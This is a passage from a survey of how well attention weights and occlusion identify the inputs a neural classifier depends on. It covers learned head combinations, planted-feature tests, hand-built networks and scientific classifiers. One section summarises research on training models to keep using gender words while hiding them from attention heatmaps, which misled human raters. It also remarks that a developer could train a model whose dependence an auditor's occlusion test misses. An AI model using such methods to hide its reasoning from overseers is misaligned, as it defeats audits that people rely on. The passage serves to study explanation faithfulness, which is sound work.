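| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | With coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The average ranks the first sentence highest, while the learned combination ranks the third sentence highest. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives a real example from Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model that had to find a football player's shortest field goal in a match report. One head in layer 19 attended to 27, 21 and 25, the distances of his three field goals. Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

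Researchers tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, using prompts that contained news articles, web pages or Wikipedia passages. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, where the sources included sentences from the model's own reasoning. For 400 prompts from each data set, they measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score, which correlates the predicted and measured effects of removing random sets of sources.

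AT2 consistently beat plain averaged attention and gradient size. It performed about as well as ContextCite with many removals per answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

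The linear datamodeling score suits AT2 and ContextCite because both are fitted to random removals, and the score measures how well they predict the effects of such removals. The top-5 drop is a useful check because it removes a few selected sources instead, and it gave broadly the same results. Neither measure shows how well AT2 would predict a leave-one-out score, which is the effect of removing a single sentence from an otherwise complete document.

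In an experiment on HotpotQA, a data set where each answer requires two of several passages, researchers kept only the passages with the highest scores and had the model answer again. Answers improved more with AT2's selection than with that of averaged attention or of ContextCite's procedure with 32 removals. But the researchers compared the answers with the correct ones, and a selection can improve the answers by leaving out a misleading passage that had influenced the model, so the experiment doesn't directly test faithfulness.

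Fitting AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs at least 32 for every answer, so AT2 begins to save computation after about 2,000 answers. Once fitted, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass on Llama, even when it had to recompute attention weights that the fast software had discarded.

AT2 still adds up a separate score for each source, so it can't represent two sentences that matter only in combination. The paper also mentions that attention weights don't show which evidence supported the word the model selected, because attention helps produce probabilities for all possible next words. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both.

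### Predicting removals in visual reasoning models

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to models that write out their reasoning about an image before answering. The researchers wanted to show users, while the model is still writing, which part of the image each step of the reasoning depends on. Exact occlusion is too slow for this because every step would need a separate run for every region.

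vStream divides the image into regions such as objects or blocks of text, typically 16 to 128 per image. It measures a region's effect on a reasoning step as the drop in the step's log-probability when the model can't attend to that region in any layer. Like AT2, it then fits a linear model with one coefficient per attention head to predict these effects from attention weights. The fit uses 2,000 examples, each with 32 random sets of removed regions. The measurements and fitting took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

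Kang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, science, documents, code and everyday photographs. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four models' averages.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
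| Input gradient | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| Token activation maps | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.7–2.1 |
| vStream | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Random scores reach about 0.3 on the first measure, presumably because they are all positive, so removing more regions increases both the predicted and the real effect even if the scores are unrelated to which regions matter. Averaged attention is only about 0.1 above this baseline, while the learned combination is about 0.4 above it. If the top-5 drop uses natural logarithms, removing the five regions that averaged attention ranks highest typically leaves a reasoning step with about three quarters of its original probability, while removing vStream's top five leaves a little over a third.

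The averaged weights and the learned combination use the same heads, so the attention weights must contain much more information about removal effects than their average does. This may be because some heads mainly copy what they attend to, so their high weights go with large contributions to the output. That isn't true of heads that put most of their weight on an attention sink or a comma. We can use the coefficients to identify which heads' weights are informative, but we can learn the coefficients only by measuring the effects of removals. The results support using attention to predict occlusion scores quickly, but not reading the raw weights as importance scores.

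Coefficients learned from one kind of task carried over only partly to others. On the Qwen model, coefficients learned from mathematics alone had a linear datamodeling score of 0.72 on mathematics but 0.54 on documents. On documents, averaged attention scored 0.42, and coefficients learned from a mixture of all tasks scored 0.74. Someone who uses such a system on a new kind of image should therefore measure the effects of some removals on it first.

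The predictions were also less accurate when the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues learned the coefficients only from examples with correct final answers. In examples with wrong answers, the agreement between predicted and measured effects began to fall after about a fifth of the text. A user looking for mistakes would most want to examine these examples.

The measured effects can understate how much the model depends on a blocked region, because neighbouring vectors already contain some information about it and the model keeps the text it has written so far. If the model writes in an early step that there is a white rook on b4, it can rely on that sentence in a later step. Removing the square from view may then have little effect, although the model originally learned about the rook from the image.

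Kang and colleagues compared vStream with gradients, relevance propagation and activation maps, but not with scores based on measuring the effects of removals, such as ContextCite's. When a conclusion matters, we can still remove the suggested region and see whether the prediction changes. In *When, Where, and Why*, Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) build this check into a system for analysing faces in videos. The system locates a region with an attention map, then covers it to test whether the prediction depends on it. They count an explanation as faithful only if altering the region it identifies changes the prediction more than altering a random one.

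## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Experimenters can know which features a classifier uses before computing any score if they design the data so that only certain features predict the class, or build a network by hand. They check that the model solves the task, which confirms that it uses those features, and then see which score identifies them. This avoids treating one score as the standard for another, as correlation studies do. It also avoids a problem with removal tests, which are partly biased towards occlusion because both work by removing features.

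Adding an informative feature to the data isn't enough to establish the right answer in advance, because the classifier may not use it. Suppose most X-rays that show cancer come from a hospital that prints a timestamp on its images. A network trained on this data may rely on the timestamp, or it may recognise tumours. If a heatmap doesn't highlight the timestamp, we can't tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the network never used the timestamp.

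### Forcing a classifier to rely on certain words

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this uncertainty by changing the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then add a new feature that matches the new labels. A model that ignores the new feature has an expected accuracy of at most

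$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a network that uses only tumours gets at most 80% of the new labels right on average, so a network with 95% accuracy on a large test set must be using the timestamp. With $r = 0.5$, the original image contains no information about the new label, and the probability that a model that ignores the timestamp reaches 97% accuracy by luck on 1,000 test cases is less than 1 in $10^{200}$.

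An earlier data set shows why this step matters. Adebayo and colleagues paired pictures of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds and argued that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues later found that a network trained on these pictures could classify them accurately from either the background or the animal alone.

The test of attention weights used 12,000 beer reviews with randomly assigned labels. Every article ("a", "an" or "the") was changed to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The classifier closely followed Wiegreffe and Pinter's, with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer. It reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Attention weights would pass the test if the articles received nearly all of the attention, but the articles received 8.6%, barely more than their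 7.9% share of the words.

In two further data sets, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, they were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier 11 times on each of the three data sets, always with over 97% accuracy. The table gives the average share of attention for each group of words, with the standard deviation over the runs where available and the group's share of all words in brackets.

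| Position of the informative articles | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% ± 2.4 (7.9%) | none | 89.7% (92.1%) |
| First half | 15.9% ± 25.7 (4.1%) | 5.9% ± 4.0 (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half | 12.0% ± 8.4 (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

(The 12.6% is 100% minus the other two shares.) In the last row, articles unrelated to the label received about as much attention as those that determined it.

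The standard deviation of 25.7 points is about what we would get from one run near 93% and ten near 8%. This fits the researchers' description of one run in which the classifier attended almost exclusively to the informative articles, a pattern that didn't persist when they repeated the training. The same architecture, trained on the same kind of data to about the same accuracy, can therefore produce a nearly perfect heatmap or a useless one.

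Zhou and colleagues also trained models that first select a limited share of the words and then classify the review from those words alone. Nine of the ten models selected articles almost as well as their word limit allowed, so the articles were not hard to find. These models can't explain an existing classifier, but their results show that the task has a clear answer, which the attention weights usually missed.

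The researchers didn't compute leave-one-out scores for these classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether occlusion would have done better. The design would also be difficult for occlusion, because a 100-word review contains about eight articles, many of them redundant.

### Features that matter by being absent

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures of easily confused bird species. They assigned random labels and altered the images of the positive class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Of 100 networks, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. The researchers compared five methods, including LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They did not test single-region occlusion. SHAP did best, but when the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it only 69% of the total score on average. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better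 than its absence.

Occlusion has particular difficulty detecting when a classifier depends on the absence of a feature. Suppose a network classifies an image as negative because there is no watermark in one corner. Covering that corner with grey doesn't add a watermark, so the occlusion score may be close to zero even though the network depends on that corner. We would have to insert a watermark to reveal the dependence. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues count a heatmap as correct if it highlights any region where an alteration could have appeared, even in images without one.

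### Training a model to hide the words it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether a model can keep using certain words while giving them almost no attention. They selected words that the model needs for high accuracy and added a penalty to its training loss:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in K} \alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of selected words, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is $3.5\lambda$ if the selected words receive 97% of the attention and $0.01\lambda$ if they receive 1%.

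In one task, the label of a biography depended only on whether it contained male or female pronouns. In another, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians in a data set where gender helped to predict the answer. In a third, the researchers added an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and selected all the words of the review itself. To check that the models needed the selected words, the researchers trained comparison models on texts with those words removed or anonymised. The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of attention on the selected words, which for BERT is an average over heads.

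| Task and model | Without the selected words | Ordinary training | With the penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, recurrent | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Occupation, recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Film reviews, recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |

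The gender task provides the clearest evidence. No model came close to 100% accuracy without the pronouns, so a model that reaches 100% must use them, whatever its attention weights. In the occupation task, the gender words add only about three percentage points, so most predictions may not need them. Unlike the others, the recurrent film-review model lost much of its accuracy under the penalty. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it had too few parameters to classify accurately while keeping the penalty low.

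They also identified two ways models get around the penalty. A recurrent encoder can copy information from a pronoun into neighbouring vectors before the attention layer uses them. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero in the trained gender model, it still classified over 99% of texts correctly. A simpler model without an encoder can't copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights.

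The manipulation also worked on tasks where each output depends on exactly one input position. In one, a network had to reverse a sequence. After ordinary training, the correct positions received 94.1% of the attention. With $\lambda = 1$ they received 0.01%, but accuracy was still 99.8%, compared with 84.1% for a network without attention.

To test whether the resulting heatmaps would mislead people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students highlighted biographies from the occupation models. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They still gave the manipulated heatmaps an average rating of 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

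Low attention therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a word, which matters if an auditor relies on heatmaps the developer supplies. The experiment is much weaker evidence against attention in ordinary models, where nobody penalises attention to particular words. Before the manipulation, the recurrent gender classifier gave the pronouns almost 97% of its attention, although they make up only 7.6% of the tokens.

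That result differs sharply from the one for beer reviews, where a similar architecture gave the decisive articles about 10% of the attention. The two experiments used different texts, word vectors and ways of computing attention, and neither was designed to explain why their results differ. Together they suggest that attention weights can identify the words a model needs, but not reliably.

Pruthi and colleagues didn't compute leave-one-out scores. Their penalty changes the attention weights without requiring the model to respond less to the pronouns, so we would expect deleting all the pronouns together to show that the model depends on them. Deleting them one at a time might not show this if a biography contains several. A developer who knew which replacement value an auditor would use could train a model whose dependence that test wouldn't detect.

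### Occlusion on networks built by hand

Hand-built networks allow a stricter test, because their designer knows every step of the calculation. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the parameters of four small recurrent networks by hand and compared occlusion with three gradient-based methods and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion replaced a symbol's vector with zeros and recorded the change in a class's logit. A method succeeded if its heatmap matched the one Hao expected from the task.

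One network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. It adds 0.46 to a counter for each a, subtracts 0.46 for each b, and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large values, to the final count. For "aaabb", the output is 0.43. Removing an a reduces the output to zero, so each a scores 0.43. Removing a b raises it to 0.73, so each b scores −0.30. Occlusion gets the signs right, but the scores differ in size, and Hao expected them to be roughly equal. The difference is hardly a failure of occlusion, since the output does change more when an a is removed.

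In a harder task, a network must decide whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, with the two letters in that order but possibly with other letters between them. Hao built two networks that classify every string correctly. One counts letters and pairs, and the other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter.

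In the string "aacb", the answer is yes because an a comes before the b, so a heatmap should highlight both a's and the b. Hao found that a vector of zeros returns the automaton network to its starting state, as if the string began with the next letter. The table shows the consequences and compares them with those of deleting the letter.

| Letter removed | String after deletion | Answer | String after the reset | Answer |
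|---|---|---|---|---|
| first a | acb | yes | acb | yes |
| second a | acb | yes | cb | no |
| c | aab | yes | b | no |
| b | aac | no | empty | no |

When occlusion uses a vector of zeros as the replacement value, it highlights the second a, the c and the b. The c is a false alarm caused by the zeros. Deletion would avoid it but would highlight only the b, because either a can substitute for the other. The two a's are also redundant in the counting network, where they score zero even when occlusion uses a vector of zeros. A better replacement value can therefore remove the false alarm but not the effect of redundancy.

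The fourth network reads a sequence of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. The answer depends on the last bracket still open. Occlusion highlighted that bracket in some of Hao's examples, missed it in another, and sometimes highlighted a different one.

Hao also ran a removal test on 100 random strings for the letter-pair task. He repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter and recalculated the scores until none of the four pairs remained. Any string of these letters is a legitimate input, so deletion can't create a strange one. The table shows the average percentage of letters deleted, where lower is better.

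| Order of removal | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Occlusion was the only method that did much better than random removal on the automaton network, despite its false alarms. A good result in a removal test therefore doesn't guarantee that every highlighted feature matters.

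### Adding and subtracting two numbers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses networks that learned their task from data, rather than hand-built ones. Each step in a sequence has two slots, one containing a number and the other zero. The number is in the first slot at two randomly chosen steps and in the second slot at all others. The network must add the two numbers in the first slot, or subtract the later one from the earlier. This is regression, not classification, but it lets us check both which steps receive a score and whether that score has the right sign.

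For each task, the researchers trained 50 recurrent networks with one hidden unit each. All had a mean squared error below 0.0001 on new sequences. They then checked how well each method's scores correlated with the two relevant numbers and what share of the total absolute score fell on those numbers' positions. In subtraction, the correlation should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

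| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share on the two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Subtraction, occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Subtraction, gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Subtraction, best relevance propagation | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99.3% |

The test sequences had 13 or 14 steps, so equal scores for every step would place about 15% of the total on the two relevant positions. Occlusion placed 25.4% there, which is not much better. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) discusses the same tests and points out that the network must remember which number came first to subtract them, but not to add them.

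Arras and colleagues suggest that removing a relevant number disrupts the network because every training input contained two. At the other positions, removal leaves zeros in both slots, which never happens in training because one slot always holds a number of at least 0.5. The scores at those positions may therefore reflect the unusual input rather than the number that was removed.

A replacement drawn from the training data should avoid most of the problem. If we replace an irrelevant number with another from the same range, the correct answer stays the same, and an accurate network's output should hardly change. The subtraction numbers lie between 0.5 and 1 and average 0.75, so averaging over replacements should give a score of about $n_a - 0.75$ for the first number $n_a$ and $0.75 - n_b$ for the second number $n_b$. These scores have the expected correlations of 1 and −1. The failure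 is therefore strong evidence against using a vector of zeros here, but not against leave-one-out comparisons that use values like those in the training data.

In a separate removal test on film reviews, Arras and colleagues set the accuracy change achieved by occlusion as the 100% reference, because occlusion closely resembles the test. That result alone gives no reason to expect occlusion's failure on subtraction.

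### Time series with known informative regions

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested larger networks on artificial time series. Each input has 50 variables at 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. The researchers generated noise and, in most designs, added 1 to the values in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They made 70 data sets by varying the region's size, shape and position and using seven kinds of noise.

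They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results for models with over 95% accuracy. They tested two forms of occlusion: "feature ablation", which replaces one value at a time and corresponds to the leave-one-out score, and "feature occlusion", which replaces groups of values from the same or neighbouring time steps. They also tested gradients and sampled Shapley values, but didn't score the transformers' attention weights.

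Success depended on precision (the share of highlighted values that were informative) and recall (the share of informative values that were highlighted). Both gave more weight to values with higher scores. Most combinations of method and network failed to locate the informative region reliably, and many did little better than random scores. The type of network mattered more than the method, and no method was clearly best. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all the variables at those steps.

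Grouped occlusion could produce this pattern because it gives the same score to all values removed together, but this explanation doesn't apply to replacing one value at a time. Ismail and colleagues say the exact mathematical cause remains an open question. They obtained more accurate maps when a convolutional network treated the whole series as an image, or when the series had only one variable.

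Low recall is harder to interpret than low precision, because a model can reach 95% accuracy without using the whole region. In a fixed region with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the sum of three informative values averages +3 or −3, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, so its sign identifies the class 95.8% of the time. The larger regions contain more than 875 values, and high accuracy proves only that the model uses some of them. A method that highlights only a few may therefore be describing the model correctly.

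To see which values the models needed, the researchers also masked the highest-scoring values, up to a set percentage of the total score, and measured the loss of accuracy. They used the original noise as the mask so that the series still looked natural. In most cases, the methods with the steepest losses had the lowest precision and recall. This is a reason for caution about removal tests, though part of the mismatch may arise because the models didn't need every informative value.

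Their remedy scores time steps and variables separately. It masks a whole time step and measures how much the heatmap changes, then does the same for individual variables if the time step matters enough, and multiplies the two results. This takes much more computation, but applying it to gradients in a convolutional network raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed region and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one.

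### Elliptic curves and particle jets

Two 2026 studies compare attention with measured effects in scientific classifiers. Neither plants a feature, so they provide weaker evidence than the experiments above, but mathematics and physics help us interpret the inputs.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to classify elliptic curves, which are defined by cubic equations, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). Each input was 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. For most primes $p$, the trace at position $p$ comes from counting the equation's solutions modulo $p$. Many traces at other positions are products of those at prime positions. Fifty models reached about 99% accuracy and agreed with each other on over 98.8% of the test curves.

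Konda measured effects by activation patching, not input occlusion. He ran one of the models on a rank-0 curve and a rank-1 curve, copied the internal vector at one position from the rank-0 run into the rank-1 run, and measured how far the output moved towards the rank-0 output. An effect of 1 would mean that the patched output matched the rank-0 output. The table shows averages over 200 pairs of curves, alongside the attention weights in one of the four first-layer heads.

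| Position | Effect of patching | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention in this head. Position 11 received more attention than any other position listed but was not among the ten with the largest effects. Position 13 ranked high on both measures. Attention didn't rank the individual positions correctly, but it did identify the useful kind of position, since 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across the 50 models attended more to prime positions than to composite ones.

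The comparison covers one head of one model, and even the largest effect closes only 3.4% of the gap. The low patching effect at position 11 is also puzzling. Konda found neurons whose input weights closely follow a formula from number theory, $\log p / p$, which gives position 11 about twice the weight of position 31. Traces tend to be larger for larger primes, but after allowing for their typical size, position 11 should still have slightly more influence than position 31. The two findings may be compatible, because the average effect also depends on how the traces differ between the paired curves. But we need to explain the low effect before treating the patching order as the correct answer.

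*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, by whether they began with a top quark or with a lighter quark or gluon. For each pair of particles, the model receives the logarithms of four quantities: relative transverse momentum ($k_T$), how the pair shares its momentum ($z$), angular separation ($\Delta$) and squared mass ($m^2$). A small network uses these values to adjust the attention between the two particles.

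The researchers correlated each feature with the attention weights over all pairs in 2,000 jets. In three of the four heads they report, attention correlated most strongly with $\ln m^2$, at 0.44 to 0.50. In the fourth, the strongest correlation was with $\ln\Delta$, at −0.48. They then set each feature to zero for all pairs and ran the model again. Removing $\ln k_T$ changed the average difference between the two class scores most, by 4.44, although no head's attention correlated most strongly with that feature.

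This is more like occluding a table column than a single particle. The four features aren't positions that can receive attention weights, so the comparison is with correlations between features and attention. Replacing a logarithm with zero sets the underlying quantity to 1, which is not neutral. Physicists usually define $z$ as the smaller particle momentum's share of the pair's total, which can't exceed 0.5, so setting $\ln z$ to zero creates an impossible pair. The features also overlap, since they describe the same momenta and angles.

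The direction of the effects is also unclear. Rai and Ganguly define a positive change as worse performance, but interpret a change of +2.69 after removing $\ln z$ as a slight improvement. Only the sizes of the changes are safe to use. They suggest that correlation with attention is a poor guide to which input feature affects the output most, but they don't show how well raw attention weights rank the particles.

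### Testing both scores on the same planted feature

None of the experiments described here directly compares attention weights with leave-one-out occlusion. In their text experiments, Zhou et al. and Pruthi et al. tested attention weights but not leave-one-out scores. Hao tested occlusion on networks without an attention layer, as did Arras et al. We can't compare attention's 10% on the articles in beer reviews with occlusion's 25% on the numbers in a subtraction task, because the models and tasks are different.

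A fair comparison of occlusion and attention should also include several replacement values for occluded features and several ways of combining attention heads, because these settings would affect the results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a protocol for checking whether salience methods, which score the parts of an input, reveal the word-based shortcuts that text classifiers learn. It tests many configurations of four popular methods and finds that some configurations previously dismissed as inferior do better than those recommended.

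A test could start from the beer reviews. We would assign each review a random label, plant one "a" or "the" to indicate that label, and replace all other articles with a neutral word. We would train models from several random seeds, keep only those with nearly perfect accuracy, and count how often each score ranks the planted article first. For occlusion, we would try both deleting the article, to test the model's response to missing evidence, and swapping "a" with "the", to test its response to the opposite evidence using a word that appeared in training.

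Repeating the experiment with two copies of the planted word would show how much redundancy lowers the leave-one-out scores, and removing both copies together would confirm that the model still depends on them. Penalizing attention to the planted word during training would show whether the word still gets a high occlusion score when its attention weight is low.
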